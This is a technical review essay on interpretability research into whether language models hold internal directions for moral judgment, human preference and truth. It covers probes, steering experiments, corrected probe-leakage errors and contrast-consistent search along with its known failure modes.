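The researchers ran the phrases through 14 Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt first called a sunny day good and a flat tyre bad, then gave the phrase, followed by either "is morally" or just "is". The score was the total probability of 14 positive next words, such as "acceptable", minus that of 14 negative ones, such as "wrong". The difference in score between the two versions of a phrase measures how much more positively the model rates the better one.

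To find the attention heads behind this preference, they ran the model on the worse phrase but replaced one head's output with that head's output on the better phrase. For example, if "Mocking a crying child" scores −0.40 and copying one head's output from "Comforting a crying child" raises the score to −0.32, that head's effect is 0.08. If the effects of all the heads on this pair add up to 1.6, ignoring their signs, that head's share is 5%.

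The researchers compared shares because raw effects had been misleading. On an earlier set of pairs, the average head in Llama-3.2-1B had an effect 2.25 times as large on moral pairs as on control pairs about things like the weather, which had different endings and answer words. The ratio was only 1.03 when the non-moral pairs also ended in "is morally" and used the same answer words. Nearly every head had looked moral because of the mismatched controls, not because of moral content.

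### Shared heads and a shared direction

For each model, Liga and colleagues used the earlier pairs to select the ten heads that looked most moral and tested them on the new pairs. They divided the heads' share on moral pairs by their share on pairs about other norms. The ratio was 1.00 with the word "morally" in the prompt (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). A ratio well above 1 would have indicated that the heads specialised in morality. The heads did more than detect the word "morally", because without it they still had four to five times the share of ten random heads.

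The selection might have missed the heads specific to morality, so the researchers also chose ten heads using half of the new moral pairs and tested them on the other half. The ratio was 1.04 with the word and 0.99 without it. Heads chosen the same way for the other norms had similar or higher ratios in favour of those norms, at 1.01 and 1.12.

Replacing the output of the original ten heads with its average weakened the preference by 23% on moral pairs and 28% on other norms when the prompt contained "morally". On 400 scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark, which the researchers had not written themselves, removing the heads reduced the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads. The heads therefore contribute to the preference, but most of it remains without them. They also mattered less when a model had to choose between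 two phrases labelled A and B. In that test, they had a larger effect than every random set of heads in only six or seven of the 14 models, so the result is strongest for verdicts expressed in words like "good" and "wrong".

The heads also respond to good and bad events that don't involve conduct. Another 58 pairs described good or bad luck, such as winning or losing a raffle at a village fair. Without "morally" in the prompt, the heads had the same share on these pairs as on pairs about norms.

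The hidden states show the same overlap. The researchers averaged the difference in hidden state between the better and worse versions over half of the moral and other-norm pairs. They then added this average difference to the final token's hidden state for the remaining pairs, three quarters of the way through the layers. In all 14 models, this raised scores for moral phrases, phrases about other norms and phrases about harvests by 40% to 240% of the usual gap between the two versions. This change was smaller than those in some of the truth experiments, so it is less likely to have triggered an abnormal response.

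Directions calculated from moral pairs alone had cosine similarities of 0.72 to 0.94 with directions calculated from other norms alone. Steering along a direction found from right and wrong acts would therefore probably also change the model's verdicts on hedges and statistics.

### Features that detect a word

The researchers also examined sparse autoencoders, which Yu and colleagues used to break hidden states into rarely active components. In each of 14 autoencoders, the researchers had found between 37 and 222 components that separated moral prompts from neutral ones. On the new pairs, most of these components responded to the word "morally". They were 70% to 99% as active on a phrase about a harvest ending in "is morally" as on moral phrases with the same ending. Their activity on moral phrases fell to between 1% and 33% of its previous level when the ending was shortened to "is".

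At the end of the prompt, "socially" produced about half as much activity as "morally", and "logically" about a third as much. Opening the sentence with "Morally speaking" produced little more activity than leaving the word out, so these components mostly respond to the word at the position where the researchers measured them.

The models may still have more specific moral components. The autoencoders captured little of the difference between the better and worse versions of a pair, so they could easily have missed some. But the result does show how researchers who compare moral and neutral prompts can end up labeling something "moral" when it detects a particular word.

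### Encoding a standard and reaching a verdict

A model can use the same mechanism for every judgment and still distinguish morality from manners. Liga and colleagues gave their models five example sentences, then asked them to complete "[phrase] is a matter of". Among the words for the five standards, the most probable one matched the annotators' choice 81% to 92% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

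Moral phrases often mention topics such as theft and children, so a model might do well just by recognising the topic. To check this, the researchers wrote 35 sets of "twins" that share a scenario and differ in little besides who bears the consequence. For example, one twin is about driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt, and the other is about driving off without fastening your own. A linear classifier trained on the main pairs gave the moral twin the higher moral score about 90% of the time, so the hidden states contain information about which standard applies as well as the topic.

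This information has only a small effect on verdicts. In the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, the researchers estimated which direction makes moral words more likely than words for the other standards. When the prompt did not contain "morally", removing this direction, reversing it or swapping it for the direction of safety words mostly weakened moral verdicts by 2% to 11%. In seven of the eight models, these changes weakened the other verdicts less or not at all. Adding a similar direction, calculated from the phrases themselves, made models more likely to call a matter moral. But it also lowered the scores of every kind of phrase, perhaps because it mainly carried the negative tone of moral subjects.

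An invented model whose hidden states have two numbers shows how the two kinds of finding fit together. The first number is 1 for moral matters and −1 for others, and the second is 1 for good and −1 for bad:

| Phrase | Hidden state | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (0, 1) | Score along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comforting a crying child | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mocking a crying child | (1, −1) | 1 | −1 | 2 |
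| Inspecting the tent | (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Forgetting the tent | (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The direction (1, 0) represents which standard applies, and (0, 1) represents the verdict. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* compared moral sentences with neutral ones, and Yu and colleagues compared moral violations with breaches of social convention. Both comparisons are designed to find directions that represent the standard, so they could find distinct moral directions even in a model that reaches every verdict in the same way.

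A difference-of-means probe trained only on the two phrases about the child would learn (0, 1), and would then classify the phrases about the tent as well. It would be labelling imprudence as wrongness, even though the result would look like successful transfer. Moral wrongness can still be linearly readable, since only mocking the child scores above 1 in the last column. But to learn that direction, a probe would need training examples of foolish acts labelled "not morally wrong".

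### When morality affects grammar and price

Each of these pairs involves mainly one standard, so the study doesn't show what happens when two standards conflict. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) created such conflicts in *Value Entanglement*. They started with 17 actions, ranging from donating a kidney to attacking a crowd, and wrote each in four versions with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. For example, "I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes" describes a morally good action ungrammatically. In a second set, they kept the grammar correct and added an irrelevant object at one of four price levels, such as a $25 Casio watch or a $7,500 Omega.

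People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost uncorrelated (0.05), and morality was equally unrelated to price by design. In Qwen2.5 7B's ratings, morality had a correlation of 0.46 with grammar and 0.73 with price. For example, on a scale from −10 to 10, the model gave a grammar score of −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning children at a rest stop, while people gave it an average of 8.22.

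The influence ran almost entirely one way. Errors in the sentence barely affected the same model's moral ratings, which had a correlation of 0.97 with human ones. Many other models showed the same pattern. These results suggest that moral value affects models' ratings of other things, not that models have a poor grasp of ordinary moral opinion.

Eleven of the 31 models in the main comparison showed a significant link between morality and grammar, all open-weight models from the Qwen2.5, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo families. The link was not significant in GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, or in the open-weight models GPT-OSS, Qwen3 32B and Kimi K2.5. GPT-3.5, a much older closed model, had a correlation of 0.56 between its grammar ratings and human moral ratings, so the division is not simply between open and closed models. The price effect was more common, appearing in 19 models, including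 GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite but not the larger GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Some of this may come from the models misunderstanding the question. When Cho and colleagues added a definition of each kind of value to the prompt, the grammar effect remained significant in six of the 11 models and the price effect in five of the 19. Asking for step-by-step reasoning removed the grammar effect in all 11 models and left the price effect in four of the 19.

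Pleasantness doesn't explain the grammar effect well. The researchers wrote morally neutral sentences about pleasant and unpleasant things, such as a hot bath and a decomposing rat. Across the 11 models, pleasantness correlated with grammar ratings at 0.18 on average, about half the correlation for morality. This comparison may favour morality somewhat, because a dead rat is much less unpleasant than an attack on a crowd. But in Qwen2.5 7B, morality still predicted grammar ratings after adjusting for pleasantness, in new sentences that varied morality and pleasantness more independently. Pleasantness may explain part of the price effect, since it correlated significantly with price ratings in eight of the 19 models.

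### What the three vectors show

To look for the same overlap inside the models, Cho and colleagues calculated difference-of-means directions for morality, grammar and price, each from separate examples, and measured where the test sentences fell along each direction. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between positions along the moral and grammar directions peaked at 0.75, at layer 21. As in the ratings, a sentence's position along the grammar direction depended on both its grammar and its morality, while its position along the moral direction depended only on its morality. Base models showed overlap too, so it can arise in pretraining. The overlap may exist because people use the word "good" for deeds, sentences and objects.

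The results for price are harder to interpret. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between positions along the moral and price directions was 0.37 at an early layer but −0.80 at layer 17, so the relationship between the two directions varies by layer. Overlap in the hidden states also doesn't always affect the model's answer. In Qwen3 32B, morality clearly influenced the position along the grammar direction but had no significant effect on the model's grammar ratings.

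The researchers therefore intervened on the moral direction d while the models were giving ratings. Ordinary ablation had no reliable effect, so they subtracted twice the hidden state's component along d:

h_new = h − 2(d·h)d, where d has length 1

This reverses the state's position along d instead of removing it, so a position of 3 becomes −3. Reversing it in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and human ones from 0.92 to 0.68 on a separate set of scenarios. The model's grammar ratings moved closer to human ratings, and the correlation between its price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Ratings of animal size did not change. The other two models tested gave similar results.

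The improvement suggests that moral information had been interfering, but in the simplest case, reversing that information shouldn't help. If a grammar rating were g + 0.5m, where g is grammar and m is an unrelated moral value, reversing m would give g − 0.5m, which is just as inaccurate. The improvement makes more sense if the model stores moral information in several places, so that reversing one copy partly cancels the others. The moral ratings fit this explanation, since they still agreed fairly well with human ratings after the reversal.

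### Labels that could isolate morality

Most of the models Cho and colleagues tested could separate moral value from grammar and price when asked to rate it, which gives some reason for optimism about teaching a model morality. But a developer who trains on labelled acts relies on the labels to make that distinction. If every act labelled "right" is also pleasant and prudent, the labels fit rightness, pleasantness and prudence equally well, just as labels on ordinary facts fit both truth and likelihood. The shared direction that Liga and colleagues found would also fit those labels.

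People can supply examples that break this pattern, because they can usually tell when morality conflicts with pleasure or self-interest. For example, Dana may need the money in the wallet she returns, and a flattering lie may please everyone who hears it. Such examples make it harder for a probe to succeed without using morality, but it may still rely partly on pleasure and self-interest. As in the earlier example of truth and likelihood, it could classify all of these examples correctly and still get others wrong, such as an act that is slightly wrong but very pleasant and prudent for the person who does it. The training data therefore also need to include acts of this kind.

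## Do models have a direction for human preference?

Developers train chat models largely on comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same request and picks one. If a pretrained model already has a direction for what people prefer, training on these comparisons only has to identify that direction, even if some of the picks are careless. Several papers report "preference directions", but they use the term differently, and the strongest results are about what models choose rather than what people prefer.

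### Whose preference?

Human preference, the model's own preference and a persona's preference can all differ. Suppose Ruth asks a model whether her short story is ready to send to a magazine. One answer praises the story, and the other explains that its ending contradicts its beginning. The human preference is the answer that Ruth, or a rater standing in for her, picks. The model's own preference is what the default assistant chooses when offered options, such as reviewing a story or solving an equation. A persona's preference is what the model chooses while playing a character, such as a critic who hates short stories. A model could predict which answer Ruth would pick without preferring that answer itself.

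The intended concept in preference training is human preference, or more exactly, the answer Ruth would pick after a closer look. The data contain only the answer she actually picked. A direction for human preference must at least predict people's picks.

### Reward models are linear by design

Many developers first train a reward model, which gives each answer a score, and then train the chat model to write answers that score highly. In the early version that *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes, the reward model starts as a copy of the language model with a new last step, a random linear function that turns the final hidden state into one number. *Everyone Deserves A Reward* (2023) describes a similar design. If h(x, y) is the final hidden state for request x and answer y, the score is

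r(x, y) = w·h(x, y)

Training then adjusts the reward model to reduce

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen answer) − r(x, rejected answer))

The loss is 0.69 when the two answers score the same and 0.13 when the chosen answer is ahead by 2.

Every reward model of this kind has a preference direction, w, by design. We can infer little about the pretrained model from this, because training changes both w and the weights that produce h. If raters had always picked the answer with more commas, the same procedure would have produced a direction for the number of commas.

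A fairer test is to freeze the model and train only w. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) did this with models that take images and text as input, using captions and altered versions of those captions as training data. A linear readout was enough for a strong reward model. But the signals it picked up depended on the layer and the training pairs, and readouts with similar benchmark scores could be good at different things. Readouts that predicted preferences more accurately were not always better at choosing the best of several captions.

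### Two results that shrank

Kirin ran the frozen-model test on text and human choices, using Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a model that passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. The data came from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic collection of conversations in which a person chose between two final replies. The first version of the paper (April 2026) reported that the linear probe picked the preferred reply 84.5% of the time and a small nonlinear network did so 95.2% of the time. Two separate mistakes had inflated these results, which were later corrected to 61.5% and 64.7%.

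The linear probe read the difference between the two hidden states, Δ = h_chosen − h_rejected. To give the probe examples of both classes, Kirin had entered each pair twice, as Δ with one label and −Δ with the other, and then divided the rows between training and test sets without keeping pairs together. But for any linear score without a constant term,

w·(−Δ) = −(w·Δ)

A probe that has memorised Δ during training therefore gets −Δ right in the test without learning anything about preference. If three quarters of the test rows have their mirror image in the training set, a probe that has memorised every training row and guesses on the other test rows would score 87.5% on average.

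A similar leak lowered the score of a second probe, which labelled each reply separately as chosen or rejected. For 74% of the test replies, the training set contained the other reply to the same request, with the opposite label. Because the two replies shared a conversation, the probe tended to give the test reply the other reply's label, and it scored 21.75%, far below chance. It scored 54.9% when Kirin kept each pair together in either the training set or the test set.

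The nonlinear network had learned to prefer whichever reply came first. Kirin had trained it on replies in random order but tested it with the preferred reply always first. In a rerun of that test it scored 94.9%, and when Kirin put the preferred reply second it scored 19.2%. If s(A, B) is the network's score for A over B when A comes first, two quantities separate the effects:

content = ½[s(A, B) − s(B, A)]

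order = ½[s(A, B) + s(B, A)]

If s(A, B) is 1.4 and s(B, A) is 1.0, the content part is 0.2 and the order part is 1.2. The network picks whichever reply comes first, with a slight lean towards A. The content part alone favours the preferred reply in 64.7% of pairs.

An intermediate version of the paper overcorrected the linear probe's accuracy to 56.5%. It cut off the end of long conversations, which is the only part where the two replies differ. This made about 8% of the test pairs identical, and Kirin's scoring rule counted all of them as errors.

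### Comparing two replies or scoring each one

The first version also claimed that the model stores preference as a comparison between two replies and not as a property of each. Its evidence was that the probe on differences did far better than the probe on single replies. Even without the leaks, a linear probe could not have supported this claim, because

w·(h_A − h_B) = w·h_A − w·h_B

For example, if w = (2, −1), h_A = (3, 1) and h_B = (1, 2), reply A scores 5 and reply B scores 0. The difference h_A − h_B is (2, −1), which scores 5, the same as 5 − 0. A linear probe on differences always gives the same result as scoring each reply and subtracting. It therefore cannot represent a cycle, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because the three score differences would all have to be positive, yet they must add up to zero.

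The two linear probes differ only in how Kirin trained them. On the same pairs, they ranked the replies correctly 61.5% and 60.8% of the time. A nonlinear network can compare two replies without scoring each one separately, so Kirin trained one that took both replies as input, which reached 65.6%, and another that scored each reply alone, which reached 64.9%. The 95% confidence interval for the gap between these two networks ran from 0.0 to 1.4 points, so it is unclear whether considering the replies together helps.

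### Length and style

A probe that picks the preferred reply 61.5% of the time may still be detecting something that merely correlates with preference. Simple length rules can't explain its accuracy, though raters may take a longer answer for a more thorough one. In Kirin's data, picking the longer reply was right only 51.8% of the time, and a logistic regression on the differences in length and hidden-state size between the two replies reached 52.9%. But Kirin did not match the replies for length or compare the probe with a classifier trained only on their wording, so much of the probe's accuracy could come from tone, formatting or particular phrases.

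Kirin also tests a base model on human choices, which is rare. With the faulty shortening, the linear probe scored 55.5% on the base version of Ouro and 56.5% on the Thinking version. Counting each identical pair as half correct would add about 4 points to both scores. The weak signal therefore seems to be present before the later training.

A correlate that barely affects a reward model's accuracy can still do damage when a developer trains a chat model to maximise the reward model's score. Suppose the score is q + 0.1ℓ, where q is the answer's quality and ℓ is its length in hundreds of words. The reward model ranks answers of similar length almost entirely by quality, but a chat model can gain a full point by adding 1,000 words of padding. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, list response length, markdown formatting and emojis among the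 patterns that models exploit.

They also report that a model's deep hidden states "effectively capture human preferences". Their evidence is that two answers have more similar hidden states when people preferred both or rejected both than when people preferred only one. If preferred answers tended to be longer or better formatted, length or formatting could produce the same pattern. The researchers also built a reward model that uses the chat model's hidden states while the chat model trains. Training with this reward model raised the chat model's win rate on a standard benchmark by 5.2% to 8.0% compared with ordinary training, but by only 2.9% to 6.1% after adjusting for length.

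Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) report much higher probe accuracies in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*. Their linear probes, trained on three instruction-tuned models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, picked the better of two answers 77% to 89% of the time. After the models had further preference training with a method called KTO, accuracy rose to between 92% and 97%.

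These figures are weak evidence about human preference. The labels come from UltraFeedback, a dataset built from AI feedback. The probes' data include both Δ and −Δ for every pair, as Kirin's did, and the paper does not say whether the researchers kept the two in the same split. It also reports no control for length.

The same study suggests that a probe's accuracy at reading preferences from a model is a poor guide to how well the model behaves. KTO raised the probe's accuracy on Llama-3.2-3B from 84% to 96%, but the model's score on a conversation benchmark barely changed (6.33 before and 6.31 after). Another method, ORPO, made the model's answers much worse, cutting its score to 2.12, yet the probe was still 79% accurate.

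Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, studied the effect of tuning by comparing the base and tuned versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 80 human preference pairs. Copying a middle layer's hidden states from the tuned version into the base version made the base version favour the preferred replies more strongly. This suggests where tuning changes the model, but it doesn't show that the base version already had a preference direction. Chaudhury measured preference as the difference in log-probability between whole replies, which also depends on their length because each added token lowers a reply's probability.

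### What models choose for themselves

Research on models' own preferences starts from their choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between outcomes from a set of 500, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They presented pairs in both orders and summarised each model's choices by giving every outcome x a mean utility μ_x and a variance σ_x²:

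P(model chooses x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x's mean is one point higher than y's and both variances are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time.

This formula predicted larger models' choices more accurately than smaller models' choices, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle. Mazeika and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict the means and variances from the hidden states for single outcomes. As models got larger, the probes' accuracy approached that of utilities fitted directly to the choices. The researchers take this as evidence that the models represent utilities internally. But the text alone would predict many of the choices, because outcomes such as an asteroid impact and a fall in poverty differ so plainly in how good they are.

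Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, tested this alternative. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B repeatedly choose which of two tasks to carry out. The tasks came from a pool of 6,000 that included everyday requests, mathematics problems and harmful requests. From these choices they fitted a utility score for each task. According to *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier account of the work, each task appeared in about 15 comparisons, and the scores from repeat runs correlated at 0.94 with the originals. The model strongly preferred mathematics and fiction and strongly avoided harmful requests.

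Gilg and colleagues trained a linear probe on 4,000 tasks to predict a task's utility from the hidden state at the marker that ends the user's turn. They then tested it on separate tasks. In a harder test, they left out each of 14 topics in turn during training and predicted the utilities of tasks on the omitted topic.

| Model | Correlation on new tasks | Correlation on new topics |
|---|---|---|
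| Gemma-3-27B | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Qwen-3.5-122B | 0.94 | 0.87 |

For comparison, they trained a linear probe to predict the same utilities from the output of a text encoder, a separate model that turns a text into a vector describing its content. The probes on both language models beat this baseline, and by a wider margin on new topics. The hidden states therefore contain information about the models' choices that a linear probe can't get from the encoder's vector.

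The probe's score also changed when a prompt changed the model's choices. After an instruction such as "You adore cheese", the change in a cheese task's score had a correlation of about 0.95 with the change in how often the model chose that task. The correlation was still 0.88 when the prompt set up conflicting preferences, for example when the model was told that it loves cheese but finds maths tedious and was then offered a maths problem about cheese.

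### The same direction under an evil persona

If the direction represents what the current persona prefers, its ranking of tasks should change when the persona does. Gilg and colleagues paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics and, for each request, inserted a reply that carried it out. They subtracted the direction's average score for harmless replies from its average for harmful ones, first with the default assistant and then with a prompt that made Gemma play an evil character.

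| Readout | Default assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Gemma's hidden states | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Probe on the text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Gemma's probe was trained only on the default assistant's choices, yet it rated harmful replies higher under the evil persona. The text encoder was given the same conversation, including the persona prompt, and still rated harmful replies lower. This makes it less likely that the probe was only responding to the prompt's wording. However, the difference in ratings changed sign only in Gemma, and only when the researchers read the hidden state after the reply. The difference shrank towards zero without changing sign at the end of the user's request in Gemma and at both positions in Qwen.

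The probe also predicted the evil persona's choices among ordinary tasks, but only weakly. Its predictions had a correlation of +0.24 with the evil persona's utilities, which accounts for only about 6% of the variation. A probe that tracked only the assistant's preferences would tend to give a negative correlation, because the two personas' utilities had a correlation of −0.15. The researchers tested seven personas, including the default assistant, and a probe trained on any one of them predicted every other's choices better than the similarity between their preferences would suggest. This transfer may depend on how the persona is created. When the researchers trained Qwen to be a sadist instead of prompting it, probes for the default assistant and the sadist did not transfer to each other.

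The direction that predicts task choices also separates true from false statements. On 500 true and 500 false statements about facts that both models know, the average scores differed by 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen. If the scores are normally distributed, these gaps correspond to AUROCs of about 0.91 and 0.82. The text encoder did about as well, so the separation is weak evidence of anything specific to the language models. Prompting Gemma to be a compulsive liar reversed the gap to −1.84, so the direction does not track truth independently of the persona. The direction may be another case of the general good–bad signal that moral judgments seem to share with other evaluations.

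### Steering the choice

To test whether the direction affects Gemma's choices, Gilg and colleagues added it to the layer 23 hidden states for one task's description and subtracted it from those for the other's. They tested 150 pairs of tasks, each in both orders. The largest change was 6% of the typical length of a hidden state, smaller than many of the changes in the truth and moral experiments. The chance that Gemma chose a task rose from about 0.01 with the largest subtraction to about 0.99 with the largest addition. Random directions of the same size had no effect.

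Steering only one of the two tasks worked less well. Steering negatively on a harmless task made Gemma avoid it, but steering positively made Gemma only slightly more likely to choose it, perhaps because Gemma already rated most harmless tasks highly. Steering both tasks also worked while Gemma played other characters, moving the average chance of choosing a task from about 0.05 to 0.95. The direction doesn't simply strengthen obedience to the persona prompt, because steering could make the evil persona choose a harmless task over a harmful one. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the direction might make a task more prominent instead of more attractive.

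The study found no comparable steering effect in Qwen, even though the probe predicted Qwen's choices better than Gemma's. Its causal evidence therefore comes from one model.

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, found a related effect in more models and traced when it appears in training. They had each model write about two zones with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7", then had it reprocess the finished text while they steered its hidden states during the passages about one zone. They steered along a difference-of-means direction from passages about unpleasant feelings to passages about pleasant ones. After switching the steering off, they asked the model which zone it wanted to continue in. The visible text was the same in every condition, but five of the seven models reliably leaned towards a zone after positive steering and away from it after negative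 steering.

Across training checkpoints of OLMo-2-32B, the effect was nearly absent in the base model and still small after training on example answers. It emerged mainly during direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Training on preferences may help create the link between a good–bad signal and choice. If so, evidence from chat models can't show that a pretrained model already has that link. Steering also changed the models' predictions of which zone another person would choose about as much as it changed their own choices. Berg and Kaiser conclude that the models treat the signal as a property of the zone that applies to anyone choosing.

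### How far apart the evidence is

Kirin reports the share of pairs ranked correctly, while Gilg and colleagues report correlations. A standard formula gives a rough conversion. If predicted and actual utilities are jointly normal with correlation r, the prediction ranks a random pair correctly with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The correlations of 0.87 and 0.94 then correspond to about 83% and 89% of pairs, compared with 61.5% for human preference, which corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.35.

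This comparison exaggerates the difference. Gilg and colleagues predicted utilities that combine many choices by one model, while Kirin predicted single picks by people, who make mistakes and disagree. Two replies to the same request are also usually closer in appeal than a maths problem and a harmful request. Better data could narrow the gap. Even so, results from new topics, changes of persona and, in Gemma, steering support a direction for the model's own choices. Kirin's evidence for a human preference direction comes from one model family and one dataset, and it includes no test of whether the model uses the direction.

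The stronger evidence, about models' own preferences, can't replace the weaker evidence about human preferences, because a model can make choices that people wouldn't endorse. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They also used a language model to simulate a citizens' assembly with profiles drawn from US census data. Before any training on the assembly's preferences, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct matched the majority on only 73% of choices. Knowing that a model likes mathematics also doesn't tell us which of two proofs a student would find clearer.

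When the assistant's choices match what people want, that may be because its training succeeded. A developer who used the model's own preference direction as a guide to human preference would be assuming that the training had succeeded. The direction would be least reliable where the training had failed, and under an evil persona it could rank the harmful answer first.

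## Can the truth direction be found without labels?

A developer who can't rely on human labels or on the model's own preferences might search for truth by its logical structure: if a statement is true, its negation is false. If truth were the most prominent concept with this structure in the model's hidden states, the search would find the truth direction without any labels. There would then be no labelling mistakes for a model to copy, and no human verdicts for a human simulator to match.

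### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, turned this idea into a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It works as follows:

1. Answer each yes-no question both ways to make a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one of the two is true.
2. Run both texts through the model and record the hidden state at the last token of each.
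3. Subtract the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state and the average "No" state from every "No" state. Without this normalisation, the main difference within each pair would be the final word.
4. Fit a linear probe that gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version.

The probe learns by minimising the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs:

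consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence loss = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could meet that condition by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term favors probes that give one of the two versions a probability close to 0.

| Probe's output | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours "Yes" | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
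| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Rejects both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| Accepts both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The final answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.85 in the first row. The losses don't determine which end of the direction means "true", since a probe that is confidently wrong about everything also has a low loss. Burns and colleagues reported whichever reading was more accurate on the test questions, which uses a little information from the labels. They suggest avoiding this by joining two statements, A and B, that the probe puts on opposite sides. One of them must be false, so "A and B" is false, and the side where the probe puts it should be the false side.

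They tested six models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and questions about a passage. One model had already trained on nine of the datasets, so these averages cover the other five:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Asking the model directly, adjusted so that it gives each answer half the time | 67.2% |
| CCS | 71.2% |
| First principal component of the differences within pairs | 70.1% |
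| Logistic regression with labels | 83.7% |

CCS also transferred between datasets. A probe trained on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, and sometimes a single contrast pair was enough to find a good direction. Burns and colleagues concluded that truth is a salient feature of these models.

Another test put absurd answers before each question, such as the claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The accuracy of one model's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. Most other models were unaffected, and putting correct answers in the same place had a similar effect, so the prefix may have confused the model instead of leading it to give false answers.

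Principal component analysis, in the third row of the accuracy table, came within about a point of CCS even though it doesn't use the rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true. This is a problem for the theory behind CCS, because it suggests that most of the method's accuracy comes from the contrast pairs and very little from the rule.

### Why any feature can pass

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss isn't specific to truth. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, and let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. Now consider a probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Its losses are

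consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0

confidence loss = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

The second is zero because one of h and 1 − h is always 0. This probe outputs "Yes" for exactly the questions that mention an animal, and no probe can have a lower loss.

Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so a second theorem covers the values in between. It shows that one can change any probe's answers to any others without changing its loss. Wherever an answer needs to change, the new probe outputs 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ instead of p⁺ and p⁻. This flips the sign of p⁺ + p⁻ − 1, which the consistency loss squares, so that loss stays the same. For example, (0.9, 0.2) becomes (0.1, 0.8), and the expression goes from 0.1 to −0.1.

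The replacement does change the original confidence loss, because that loss rewards probabilities near 0 but not those near 1. Farquhar and colleagues therefore used a symmetric version, the square of the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. The replacement only reorders these four numbers, so the symmetric loss stays the same.

The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training would find them. That depends on the hidden states. Suppose that after normalisation each hidden state is

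y·t·u + y·s·v

where y is +1 for the "Yes" version and −1 for the "No" version, and t is +1 if the right answer is yes and −1 if it is no. The product y·t is therefore +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, which makes u the truth direction. The third number, s, is +1 or −1 depending on some unrelated property of the question.

Both y·t and y·s change sign between the two versions, so a probe along either u or v can be consistent and confident. The difference between the two versions is 2(t·u + s·v). If u and v are at right angles with lengths 1 and 3, and t and s are balanced and unrelated, the differences have a variance of 4 along u and 36 along v. The search then returns v as the first principal component, even though the truth direction, u, is also present.

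### A planted word and Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues tested this mainly on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using probes to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The unsupervised methods did well on ordinary prompts. They then randomly added either "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and principal component analysis and a standard clustering method instead predicted which word was present. CCS's results varied with its random starting point, and many of its 50 runs predicted the word perfectly.

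Few real datasets contain anything so odd, so the next experiment used a character's opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews and gave her a randomly chosen opinion on whether the review was positive. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The effect was weaker in T5-FLAN-XXL, an instruction-tuned model, and became clear only after the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

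As Farquhar and colleagues point out, the probes may have detected only whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt. The result therefore doesn't show that the probes had found a representation of her beliefs.

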